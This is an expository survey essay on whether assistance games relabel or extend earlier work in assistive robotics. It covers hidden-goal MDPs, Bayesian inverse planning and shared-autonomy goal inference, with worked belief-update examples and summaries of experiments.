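# Assistance games, shared autonomy and Bayesian assistive robotics: new practice or a new name?

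## Helping a person whose goal is unknown

Assistive robots help people do things they have chosen for themselves, such as picking up a drink or opening a cabinet. The robot usually can't observe the person's goal directly, so it has to infer it from camera images, what the person has done so far, and a list of possible goals. Since the 2000s, researchers in planning, robotics and cognitive science have built mathematical models of this problem. In 2016, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep capable AI systems in line with what people want, introduced another model. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it is now usually called an "assistance game". The models are similar, in places even in their equations, so it is reasonable to ask whether the newest one changed how anyone works or mainly gave old work a new name.

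The example used throughout is a robot arm hanging over a table with a cup on the left and a canteen on the right. A person steers the arm with a joystick and wants one of the two objects. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that steering without help is tedious because a joystick is noisy and has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. Software could do most of the reaching if it were given the goal, but it receives only the joystick signal. The example simplifies their experiment, in which the table also held a block and the user worked two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height.

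### States, goals and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of choice step by step. It consists of states (where the arm is, whether the hand is closed), actions, a probability for each state that may follow an action, and a reward or cost at every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the arm got there. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, offer golf as an illustration: the state includes the position of the ball, the action is a choice of club and shot, and every stroke costs one. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus whatever the agent can still earn afterwards:

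$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $T$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $Q(s,a)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ now and act optimally afterwards. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

If the robot had the goal, the table with the cup and the canteen would be an MDP, and not a hard one. Without the goal it is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden. The full state is a pair $(x, g)$, with $x$ the position of the arm and $g$ the object the person wants. The robot observes $x$ but not $g$, so its policy has to work from a probability distribution over goals, which researchers call the belief and write as $b$:

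$$a = \pi^R(x, b)$$

The best such policy is generally intractable to compute, because a perfect planner would have to account for what each action achieves and what the robot would learn after it, for every possible belief about the person's goal.

Keeping the belief up to date is much easier. When the user makes a push $u$, Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance that a user with that goal would have made that push, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

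$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{b(g)\,\pi(u \mid x, g)}{\sum_{g'} b(g')\,\pi(u \mid x, g')}$$

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses this update in a "hidden-goal MDP", a POMDP in which only the user's goal is hidden.

### Two pushes to the left

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the user wants the cup or the canteen, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. The user can push left or right. A user who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.8, and one who wants the canteen does so with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented, but the method doesn't depend on them.) If the user pushes left, the robot multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of that push, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the cup and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the canteen. The cup's new probability is 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73. A second push to the left raises it to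 0.88. If the third push is to the right, which has probability 0.2 for the cup and 0.7 for the canteen, the cup's probability falls to 0.67.

Multiplying the probabilities of the pushes treats each push as new evidence, which is correct only if the push depends on the goal and the arm's current position, and not on anything that happened earlier. The robot must also count only the user's pushes as evidence. If the arm drifts towards the cup by itself and the software treats that as a sign of what the user wants, it will assign even more probability to a goal it already rated likely. To avoid this loop, Javdani and his co-authors base their predictor on user inputs only.

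The robot can assign probability only to the goals on its list. If the list contains only a cup and a canteen, the robot will divide its probability between them even when the user is pushing the joystick to reach a spoon. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, address this limitation with a language model that keeps proposing new candidate goals for a joystick-driven arm. They do not change the belief update, which they describe as "functionally identical" to the one in earlier shared-autonomy work.

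The robot must still decide how to act on its belief about the person's goal. If it headed straight for the cup after one push, it would be wrong about one time in four. It could instead wait, move forward if that brings it closer to both objects, or move in a way that prompts a more informative push.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

The likelihoods 0.8 and 0.3 are a model of the user, and most of the work in this area gets them from one formula. In a Boltzmann-rational human model, a person's chance of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value:

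$$\pi(u \mid x, g) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(x,u;g)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(x,u';g)\big)}$$

The person usually does the better thing, sometimes does something slightly worse, and rarely does something terrible. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$, the pushes are random, so the belief never changes. The person never makes a mistake when $\beta$ is very large.

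In the example, 0.8 against 0.2 means that a left push is better than a right push by a fair margin for someone who wants the cup. The weaker preference of 0.7 against 0.3 for someone who wants the canteen would make sense if the canteen stood nearly straight ahead, so that a push to the left wasted little. Doubling $\beta$ while leaving the table as it is changes the likelihood of a left push from 0.8 to 0.941 for the cup and from 0.3 to 0.155 for the canteen. A single left push then raises the probability that the person wants the cup to 0.86 instead of 0.73. The robot is surer on the same evidence only because its designer assumed a more careful user.

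The formula appears nearly everywhere in this work. Fern and his colleagues write the constant as $K$ and use the formula as a starting guess about a new user. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) writes it as $\alpha$ and treats it as a degree of confidence in an expert. Baker and her co-authors, who model how people interpret one another, write it as $\beta$, as does Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on assistance games. Javdani's group took their user model from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, which uses a closely related formula in which the probability of a whole sequence of actions falls exponentially with its cost. These similarities are evidence of relabeling, but weaker evidence than they look, because two robots can share a model of the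 user and still act very differently.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which many roboticists call inverse optimal control, asks for more than a goal. It infers the whole reward function behind a person's behaviour: perhaps the user wants the cup, but upright, and with the arm well clear of a laptop. Write $\theta$ for the reward parameters, the hidden quantities that fix the reward. Then the Bayesian version of IRL is the belief update again, with $\theta$ where the goal was and a series of observed actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ in place of one push:

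$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\theta) \prod_i \pi(a_i \mid s_i, \theta)$$

A goal is the special case in which $\theta$ only names an object. The general case is harder because the same observed policy is optimal under many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) make this degeneracy a central issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and add heuristics to pick one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir instead keep a probability distribution over the candidates.

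### One table, three research traditions

In shared autonomy, a person's input and the robot's own assistance jointly control one robot. Researchers in this tradition want a robot arm to reach the right object quickly, with little effort from the user and without making the user feel that the machine has taken over. They typically assume that the user steers as if there were no assistance.

Bayesian inverse planning, which comes from psychology, infers a person's goal by applying Bayes' rule to a model of how a roughly rational planner would act under each goal. Baker and her colleagues tested it by comparing its inferences with those of people watching a figure move through a maze. Applied to the table, it gives the 0.73 and the 0.88. Choosing what the arm then does is a separate problem, which other researchers later combined with inverse planning.

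*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person as a second player. The person and the robot receive the same reward, only the person knows its parameters, and each can choose actions with the other in mind. A user who knows that the robot interprets the joystick has a reason to push left more decisively than reaching alone would require. Suppose this user pushes left 95 percent of the time when the cup is the goal and 5 percent of the time when it is the canteen. After one push left, a robot that expects this behavior raises its probability that the goal is the cup from 0.5 to 0.95. A robot that expects the earlier user raises it only to 0.73 after the same push. The robot's belief thus depends on the person's entire policy, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a distinctive feature of assistance games. Whether real users push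 this way is an empirical question.

The main dates, from the first assistance POMDP to the present:

- 2007: Fern and colleagues publish the conference version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, a POMDP whose hidden state is the user's goals. Ramachandran and Amir present Bayesian IRL at the same conference.
- 2008: Ziebart and colleagues publish maximum-entropy IRL.
- 2009: Baker and her co-authors test inverse planning against human judgments, having published a first version of the framework in 2005.
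- 2010: Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, introduce the name "hidden-goal MDP" and analyse how hard such problems are to solve.
- 2015: Javdani and his co-authors cast shared autonomy as a POMDP over the user's goal. They close with the hope of extending it to a stochastic game, so that the model would allow for users who adapt to the assistance.
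- 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the assistance game under its original name.
- 2024: *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* uses inverse planning to choose helpful actions, by the lowest expected cost over the inferred goals.
- 2025: *More Than Irrational* poses help for a user with limited memory as an "assistive-POMDP".
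- July 2026: Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly with little computation. They still describe the general problem as intractable.
- September 2026: Fu and colleagues publish their open-ended shared autonomy. In the same month Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, describe a robot that steers people towards points where their next move gives the goal away.

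### What would count as an answer

"Relabeled" can mean, fairly strictly, that the same model and algorithm have been given a new name. Fern and his colleagues call the person "the agent" and the helper "the assistant"; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call them "human" and "robot". If the equations and the procedure for choosing actions are the same after translating the terms and symbols, the newer work is a relabeling, whether or not that was intended.

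"Changed practice" is harder to define because it can mean several things. It may mean that robots compute different behaviour. Evidence for that would be a case where, given the same table and the same two pushes, a robot designed as a player in a game does something that a hidden-goal planner would not. To matter outside a simulation, the difference would also have to hold with real users. It may mean that researchers build different systems, which would depend on whether any of the software now used on assistive arms and in digital assistants needs the game. Or it may mean that researchers pursue different aims, for instance asking how a machine should behave when its stated objective might be wrong, where earlier work asked how to save a user thirty seconds of steering. Evidence for that would be in the problems researchers choose and what they measure.

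These can occur separately. Researchers can adopt new aims and keep running their old code, and a solver can produce new behaviour in a toy environment without anyone ever transferring it to a robot arm.

There are three views on whether assistance games were new. The first is that the methods already existed, since researchers in planning and robotics could infer hidden goals and act under that uncertainty before 2016. The second is that the assistance game added something the earlier models could not express, because they treated the person as part of the environment and so could not represent someone who chooses to inform the robot. The third is that the game changed aims more than techniques, giving people worried about misdirected machines a precise problem to work on while leaving the algorithms largely unchanged.

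## Planning for hidden goals before 2016

Most of the parts of an assistance game were published nine years before the game itself. In 2007 Fern and colleagues described software that watches a person pursue a goal, keeps a belief about the goal, and picks whichever action lowers the expected cost to the person. They also tested it with people. Their 2014 journal article gives the full theory, and the claim that the methods already existed relies heavily on it.

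### The parts of a hidden-goal MDP

The simplest of their test tasks is a small computer game, the "doorman" task. The user walks around a grid of 49 squares to fetch a resource such as wood, food or gold. Every square has four doors, the user must open a door before stepping through it, and the door shuts again one time step later. The assistant can't see what the user is after, but it can open doors ahead of the user. Fern and colleagues define a hidden-goal MDP by nine elements, and the doorman task has all of them:

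| Element | Meaning | In the doorman task |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | states of the world, visible to both sides | the user's square and which door is open, if any (245 states) |
| $G$ | a finite list of possible goals | the resources the user might want |
| $A$ | the person's actions | open a door or move in one of four directions, or pick something up |
| $A'$ | the assistant's actions | open one of four doors, or do nothing |
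| $T$ | the chance of each next state, given state, goal and action | how moves and doors change the grid |
| $R$ | rewards, counted from the person's point of view | −1 whenever the user has to open a door |
| $\pi$ | the person's policy | how likely a user who wants gold is to take each action in each state |
| $I_S$ | the distribution of starting states | always the centre square |
| $I_G$ | the distribution of goals | how often each resource is the goal |

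Each round begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal. The person and the assistant then take turns until one of them reaches the goal or time runs out. Because the goal stays the same throughout the round, a hidden-goal MDP is in effect a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, and the assistant does not know which one it is in. The assistant's policy must depend on the history of the round as well as the current state, because a move from ten steps ago may still be the best evidence about the goal.

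The person's policy $\pi$ is an input to the problem. The designer supplies it or the software estimates it, and the planner treats it as a fact about the world, like the rule that doors shut after one step. It can be any policy, including a bad one. It depends on the state, so a user can walk through a door that the assistant has just opened, but it doesn't depend on the assistant's policy.

The assistant's possible actions include doing nothing ("noop"), because help based on a wrong guess can be worse than no help. Whether this option matters depends on the task. The doorman assistant never has a reason to do nothing, since opening a wrong door leaves the user no worse off than opening none. In the cooking task, doing nothing can be better than fetching the wrong ingredient from a shelf, which puts something in the cook's way.

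### Why perfect help is out of reach

Fern and Tadepalli proved in 2010 that hidden-goal MDPs are as hard as general POMDPs in the worst case, even though only the goal is hidden, it never changes during a round, and the user's moves give evidence about it. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PSPACE-complete problem. The result holds even if the outcome of every action is certain. General POMDPs become somewhat easier in that case, but in a hidden-goal MDP the user's policy can still supply the randomness.

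Their proof turns a logic problem into an assistance problem. The user secretly picks one clause of a long formula as the goal. The user and assistant then take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, with the user choosing by coin flip, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 if the secret clause comes out true. To be sure of the reward, the assistant would have to make every clause true however the coins land, and deciding whether this is possible is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The user's moves reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases "quite pathological" and don't expect them in real assistance.

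A helper-action MDP restricts the problem to better-behaved users. Each action the person can take has a matching helper action, such as opening the north door when the person wants to go through it. The person is competent without help, accepts help whenever it suits the goal, and loses nothing by ignoring it otherwise. Each accepted offer earns a bonus of 1. An all-knowing assistant would have every offer accepted, so a real assistant's regret, or shortfall relative to the all-knowing one, is the number of offers the person turns down.

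Optimal play is still PSPACE-complete here, but a very simple rule comes close to it. The assistant keeps a list $C(H)$ of the goals that are still possible given the history $H$ of the round. For each action $a$, it finds the goals $G(s,a)$ for which a competent user would accept $a$ in the current state $s$, adds up the prior probability of those that are still on the list, and offers help with the action that scores highest:

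$$\hat\pi(s,H) = \arg\max_a \; I_G\big(C(H) \cap G(s,a)\big)$$

The rule is myopic, since it never looks beyond the next move. Its expected regret still can't exceed the entropy of the goal distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\le\; \mathcal{H}(I_G) = -\sum_g I_G(g)\log_2 I_G(g)$$

With eight equally likely goals the entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$, so the user turns down at most three offers on average, however long the round lasts. This is because every refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. Suppose the assistant opens the north door and the user goes east. If north suited at least half of the remaining probability, the refusal rules out all of those goals. If north suited less than half, so did east, because otherwise the assistant would have opened the east door. Only goals that east suits can remain, so more than half of the probability is removed. At most 1/2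 of the original probability is left after one refusal, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. Since 1/8 is a single goal, the assistant then makes no more mistakes.

The bound is lower for a more predictable user. If one of the eight goals comes up half the time and the other seven share the rest equally, it drops to about 2.4. An assistant that doesn't know the user's habits can assume that all goals are equally likely and will still never be refused more than three times. In general, no policy could improve on this by much, because Fern and Tadepalli also construct a case in which every policy has an expected regret of at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 |G|$, or 1.5 refusals with eight goals.

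The bound holds only if users take the help whenever it suits their goal and are competent enough that a refusal rules out goals for certain. A joystick user who slips now and then would break the second assumption, since one bad push could rule out the true goal for the rest of the round.

### Acting on an uncertain belief

For users who do slip, Fern and colleagues go back to the ordinary belief update and choose actions by an average. They work out $Q_g(s,a)$, the value of assistant action $a$ if the goal were known to be $g$, and weight it by the belief:

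$$H(s,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

This is the QMDP approximation, which they take from Cassandra's 1998 thesis and which Javdani's group later used for shared autonomy under the name hindsight optimization. In the example of the robot arm with the cup on the left and the canteen on the right, suppose (the numbers are invented) that moving the arm left saves the user 2 seconds if the cup is the goal and wastes 3 if it is the canteen. At even odds, the expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 seconds, so doing nothing is better. One push to the left raises the cup's probability to 0.73 and the expected gain to about 0.65 seconds, so the arm starts to move without anyone having programmed a threshold for when to step in.

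The average omits the value of learning the user's goal. It scores each action as if the goal would be known one step later, so asking the user a question, which takes time and changes nothing in the environment, never scores better than staying still. Fern and his co-authors accept this because people who pursue a goal tend to reveal it anyway, often within a few moves. They note that their model could handle questions with a little look-ahead search, but they ran no experiments with questions.

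They did test look-ahead itself, on simulated users whose policies they had learned from real ones. In the doorman task, the deepest search raised the share of saved actions from 54 to 62 percent, but it took 2.6 seconds per action, compared with 0.03 for the simple method. In the cooking task, the gain was under one percentage point. At least in these tasks, reasoning about what the assistant would learn later helped little, though the tasks contained no action whose main purpose was to learn something.

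The last quantity needed is $\pi$, which is unknown for a new user. The initial guess is the Boltzmann formula, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(K \cdot Q)$, where $Q$ is computed from a model that leaves out the assistant's actions. The guess therefore assumes a user who plans sensibly as if no help were available. It is encoded as a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a set of imaginary observations. If the prior is worth ten observations and the formula gives a left push probability 0.8, the software starts with counts of eight pushes to the left and two to the right. After ten real pushes in the same situation, four of them to the left, its estimate is 12/20, or 0.6. A larger prior makes the assistant steadier at first but slower to adapt to an unusual user.

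### Doors, recipes and folders

Twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University used the assistant in two tasks. In the doorman task, the system told each student which object to fetch but did not tell the assistant. One version of the heuristic re-estimated the user's policy after each round and judged each action by simulating it and then having the simulated user finish alone. It saved 55 percent of user actions. The other version kept the default user model throughout and saved 51 percent. Opening doors at random would save 25 percent. An all-knowing assistant would save only 78 percent, because the user always has to open the first door. If that first action is not counted, the saving rises to 65 percent.

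Fern and his colleagues measured these savings against the fewest actions needed to do the job without an assistant. No students worked unassisted for comparison. As they point out, this probably understates the benefit, since people working alone wouldn't always take the shortest path. With twelve users, the difference between 55 and 51 percent is too small to support a strong conclusion.

The kitchen task, also run on a screen, is closer to household robotics. Two shelves hold three ingredients each, and only one shelf door can be open at a time. The user prepares one of eight dishes, fetching ingredients in any order but mixing them before heating. The assistant can do anything except pour ingredients into the bowl, which is irreversible, or put them back on a shelf. It can take several actions in a row and ends its turn by doing nothing. The version with simulated follow-ups saved 64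 percent of user actions, compared with 54 percent for the version without them. The version without them tended to wait until its belief strongly favoured one dish.

Neither version learned about the individual cooks, because the state space was too large to update the user model after each round. The assistant still saved nearly two thirds of the actions with a user model taken directly from the Boltzmann formula. This is good evidence for the formula as a first guess in tasks where acting sensibly is easy, which the authors say are the tasks they have in mind.

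Their last test used real data, 810 requests to open or save files in a hierarchy of 226 folders. Users needed an average of 2.6 clicks to reach the right folder with the Windows default, and 1.37 with an existing tool, the TaskTracer project's folder predictor, which suggested three folders per request. The hidden-goal assistant cut the average to 1.23 through two changes. It considered every folder in the hierarchy, including ones the user had never opened, which by itself brought the average to 1.32. It also revised its suggestions when the user passed them over, which by itself brought the average to 1.34. Ignoring three suggested folders is evidence against all three, but the older tool predicted only once per request and so couldn't use that evidence.

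The simulated users in this test accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the path, as the model assumes. Real people overlook suggestions, so the figure of 1.23 is better read as the method's performance when the user model is right. Fern and his colleagues also concede that cheaper, purpose-built programs could handle all three tasks. They wanted one method that a designer could apply to any of them by writing down the actions, the costs and the possible goals.

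### Handwashing and game sidekicks

An earlier paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005), used a POMDP to model a system that prompts a person with dementia through washing their hands. They solved both a fully observable and a partially observable version, and professional caregivers judged the resulting policies useful. That judgment doesn't measure how many more people washed their hands unaided.

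The handwashing system always has the same known goal, clean hands. The hidden quantity, as Fern and colleagues describe it, is whether the person's responsiveness to prompts is low or high, and the software estimates this to choose a prompting strategy. The model therefore includes a reaction to the helper, but treats it as a trait of the person rather than a choice made with the helper in mind. The model has a single goal and 1,280 states, so the designers could solve it exactly before anyone used it, whereas the folder assistant has to solve its problem repeatedly as its information about the user changes. Fern and colleagues suggested combining the two, so that an assistant would infer both what a person wants and how the person responds to help.

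Computer games were a safer setting for researchers to test helpers that act as partners. CAPIR (2011), by Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, splits a cooperative game into subtasks, solves each as an MDP, and infers which one the human player is working on so that a computer-controlled companion can help. POMCoP (2012), by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, plans over beliefs instead, so its sidekick can work out that asking a question, or waiting for the player to reveal their intention, is worth the delay. Helpers that act in order to learn a person's intention therefore existed before 2016.

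### How people read goals from movement

The planners assumed their user model was correct. Meanwhile, psychologists were asking whether people use a similar model to interpret one another. The idea goes back to Baker and colleagues in 2005. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, tested it in two experiments on goals inferred during and after a movement. The fullest version is a 2009 article by Baker and colleagues, which reports three experiments.

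Participants watched a dot, introduced as a member of an alien species, move through a maze towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. The animation stopped partway and they rated how likely each place was to be the goal. The model computes these probabilities with the Boltzmann formula and the belief update, and penalises each step in proportion to its length. In some mazes a solid wall stood between the dot and the goals, and in others the wall had a gap. Participants and the model both treated walking around the wall as evidence against B when a gap offered a shorter route there, but not when the wall was solid.

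Baker and his co-authors compared several assumptions about goals. In the first model the dot has one goal and sticks to it, in the second it may switch goals along the way, and in the third it may have a subgoal to visit first. The rival to all of them is a simple heuristic that guesses the place towards which the dot last moved. The correlations with people's judgements, cross-validated to guard against overfitting, were:

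| Task | One fixed goal | Goal may switch | Subgoal allowed | Last-move heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the goal during the movement (16 people) | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judging afterwards what the goal had been (16 people) | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predicting a future path (23 people) | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Inverse planning's correlation of 0.97 is barely higher than the 0.96 in the last column for the heuristic, which infers the goal from the dot's latest moves. On most paths, the dot is going to the place it just moved towards, and any sensible method will find that out. The heuristic fails when the latest steps fit two goals equally well and only the earlier path separates them. After the dot had gone around a wall that had a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic rated them about equal. The prediction task distinguishes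 the models more clearly. People who had watched a dot make the same detour several times expected it again from a new starting point, and only the model with subgoals predicted that.

The hidden-goal MDP, in the first column of the table, performed worst of the four models in all three tasks. It assumes that a person picks one goal and keeps it until the round ends. If someone reaches for the cup and then decides on the canteen, an assistant using this model will treat them as a clumsy person who wanted the canteen all along. Letting the goal change with some small probability at each step would fix this, but Fern and his colleagues did not include that in their original model.

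These experiments are also limited as evidence about users. They compare the model with the judgements of people watching animated dots, whose movements the experimenters designed. A close fit shows that observers expect others to act roughly as a Boltzmann planner would. For a robot, the formula must describe how the person holding the joystick acts, which is a separate claim. Even among observers, the best-fitting value of $\beta$ for the leading model was 2 in the first task, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third, so designers have no single human value to copy.

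### Recognising a helper

In the same year a group that included Baker and Tenenbaum extended the approach to two characters, one of whom may be trying to help the other. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, gave the second character $j$ a reward built out of the first character's:

$$R_j(S,A_j) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(S,A_i)\big] - c(S,A_j)$$

The term $c$ is the cost of $j$'s own effort. If $\rho$ is positive, $j$ gains when $i$ does well and will try to help. If $\rho$ is negative, $j$ will get in the way. The definition isn't tied to any particular behaviour, so pushing someone towards a flower, clearing a boulder from the path and stepping aside can all count as helping if they raise the other agent's expected reward.

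Twenty adults watched 96 clips of a small and a large character moving through a maze with a flower and a tree in it. After each clip, they said whether the large character wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping or was hindering. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.83 overall and at 0.86 for helping. A model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the characters, reached 0.77 overall. The researchers had fitted the cue model directly to the participants' answers, so its narrow defeat is stronger evidence against it than the gap in correlations alone would be. Much later, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argued that people consider both whether someone intended to help and what would have happened without them.

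The helper in Ullman and colleagues' model is rewarded when someone else does well, which is close to the shared reward of an assistance game. But this helper already knows what the small character wants, and only the spectator does not. Fern's assistant shares the user's reward without knowing what that reward is. In both models, the one being helped ignores the helper's reasoning. Ullman and colleagues have the small character treat the large one as something that moves at random, with a preference for moves that take little effort, and they deliberately stop the chain of "I think that you think" after one level.

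### The person who doesn't notice the helper

Fern and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that their model assumes the person is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant". They also knew of the interactive POMDP, a framework in which each side models the other's beliefs. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had worked on it by 2004. Fern and colleagues judged it more general and more complex than they needed, but thought it would be interesting to drop the assumption if the problem stayed tractable.

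The doorman task shows a drawback of the assumption. Suppose two routes to the gold are equally short, but one begins along the corridor that also leads to the food, while the other turns off at once. The two routes are equally good for a user alone in the grid, so the $\exp(K \cdot Q)$ prior gives each a probability of one half. But a user who knows that the assistant is trying to guess the goal has a reason to turn off at once, because the right doors will start to open sooner.

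A hidden-goal MDP can represent this user, since $\pi$ can be any policy. After enough rounds, the learned policy would favour the early turn, and the assistant would guess the goal sooner. But the assistant would still treat the early turn as a habit, like a preference for walking on the left. The model doesn't let the user's policy depend on the assistant's, so the planner can't predict that the user would go back to taking either route if the assistant stopped responding to the hint.

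## Shared autonomy: from blending commands to planning over goals

In the doorman game, the assistant opened doors and the user walked through them, so their actions stayed separate. On a robot arm, the person and the software command the same motors at the same time, and their commands may conflict. Roboticists have faced this problem since at least 1963, when Goertz described manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. By 2016 they could either mix the two commands or plan one motion that allowed for every goal the person might have. The second method is essentially Fern's approach, applied to a physical arm and tested with people using joysticks.

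### Mixing two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat assistance as a blend of two policies, the user's and the robot's. Their earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), gives the formula. If $U$ is the position to which the user's command would take the arm next, and $P$ is the position to which the robot's own plan would take it, the arm goes to

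$$(1-\alpha)\,U + \alpha\,P$$

The arbitration function $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the user does all the steering, to 1, where the robot does. Much older work fits the same formula. A force field that pushes the arm away from obstacles is a blend with a constant $\alpha$. A robot that takes over once the hand is near an object has an $\alpha$ that jumps from 0 to 1.

To compute $P$, the robot first picks the likeliest goal and then plans a path to it, which is why this approach is called predict-then-blend. The prediction step is already Bayesian. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a user's path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, and after some simplification they score each goal $g$ by

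$$P(g \mid \text{path}) \propto P(g)\,\frac{\exp\big(-C(S \to U) - C^*(U \to g)\big)}{\exp\big(-C^*(S \to g)\big)}$$

Here $S$ is the user's starting position, $C$ is the cost of the path so far, and $C^*$ is the cost of the best possible path between two points. A goal becomes less probable if reaching it through $U$ would be a long detour. On recordings of eight users, this predictor identified the right object for significantly more of each movement than a rule that picked the nearest object.

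The user gets little help early on because of how the robot sets $\alpha$. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that it should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction, and in their experiment they measured confidence by distance:

$$c = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance to the predicted object and $D$ is a cut-off. With an invented cut-off of 20 centimetres, confidence is zero for the whole of the long reach across the table and reaches one half only when the hand is 10 centimetres from the cup. They mention the probability of the predicted goal as another possible measure. That would help on a table with two objects far apart, but in a cluttered scene no single object may become likely until the hand has almost arrived.

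Robots have good reason to hold back, because wrong help slows users down a lot. The same eight users, all students, guided a robot by moving their own arms while a camera tracked them. The experimenters made the robot's prediction wrong in half of the tasks. A timid version never took full control, while an aggressive one took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Wrong predictions added an average of 30.1 seconds to a task, and the aggressive version was 19.4 seconds slower overall. Dragan and Srinivasa warn against concluding that timid help is better in general, since few robots would be wrong half the time. They estimate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16 percent of cases.

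They also proposed, but did not implement, two ideas. One was an experiment in which users learn to give "intent-expressive inputs" that the robot can interpret more easily. The other was a robot that chooses actions to find out which of its guesses is right. Roboticists had therefore published both ideas by 2012, but without a model for determining when either was worth the effort.

### When the average of two safe paths is a collision

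Suppose a vase stands between the robot arm and the cup. The user steers around it on the left, while the planner has found a slightly shorter path on the right. Both paths are safe, but their average runs into the vase. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, uses cases like this to argue against linear blending. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem. Near-equal weights cause the collision, a large weight on the planner overrides the user's good choice, and a large weight on the user amounts to no assistance.

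Trautman's alternative is to consider all the paths together. He works with wheelchairs and other vehicles moving through crowds, and writes a joint probability for the user's intended path $h$, the robot's path $f^R$ and the movements $f$ of everyone else:

$$p(h, f^R, f \mid \text{data}) = \psi(h, f^R)\; p(h \mid \text{user's inputs})\; p(f^R, f \mid \text{sensor data})$$

The factor $\psi$, which he calls agreeability, is large when the robot's path stays close to the user's. The last factor favours safe and efficient paths. The robot then follows the most probable combination. If the distributions over the user's path and the robot's path are both bell curves, the most probable combination is exactly a weighted average, so linear blending is right. If either distribution has several peaks, as it does when there are two ways around a vase, the average is generally not the best choice.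 In that case, the user is already heading left, so the agreeability factor makes the left path more probable and the robot helps the user along it.

Trautman also objects that a system uses the same data twice if it predicts the goal from the user's commands, plans towards it, and then averages the plan with those commands. He sees no principled way to correct for this by adjusting the weights.

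His theorem is that blending is suboptimal under his own combined score for agreeability, safety and efficiency, whatever the definition of agreeability. It doesn't quantify the loss in practice. He ran no experiments, and a user who can see the vase may well steer away from it in time. Linear blending has survived the criticism. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on shared control for navigation, still describes it as a common starting point for policy blending.

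### Keeping every goal in the plan

Javdani and colleagues wanted a robot that could help before it had settled on a goal. Between 2008 and 2013, Demeester, Huntemann and colleagues had already modelled wheelchair driving as a POMDP with a personal model of each driver. As Trautman points out, they had to restrict the planner to choosing the next available state, and in one application it could consider only nine directions. Hauser's 2013 system planned an arm's path against a distribution of goals, but it required a squared-distance cost and assumed that no new information would arrive. Javdani's group allowed any cost for which a value function can be computed.

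Their POMDP has the familiar state $(x, g)$, the arm's position and the user's goal, and every joystick input $u$ is an observation informative about $g$. The later journal version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), points out that Fern and Tadepalli had studied this class of problems as hidden-goal MDPs. The new elements are continuous positions and motions, and a robot that responds to the user's current command as well as the goal.

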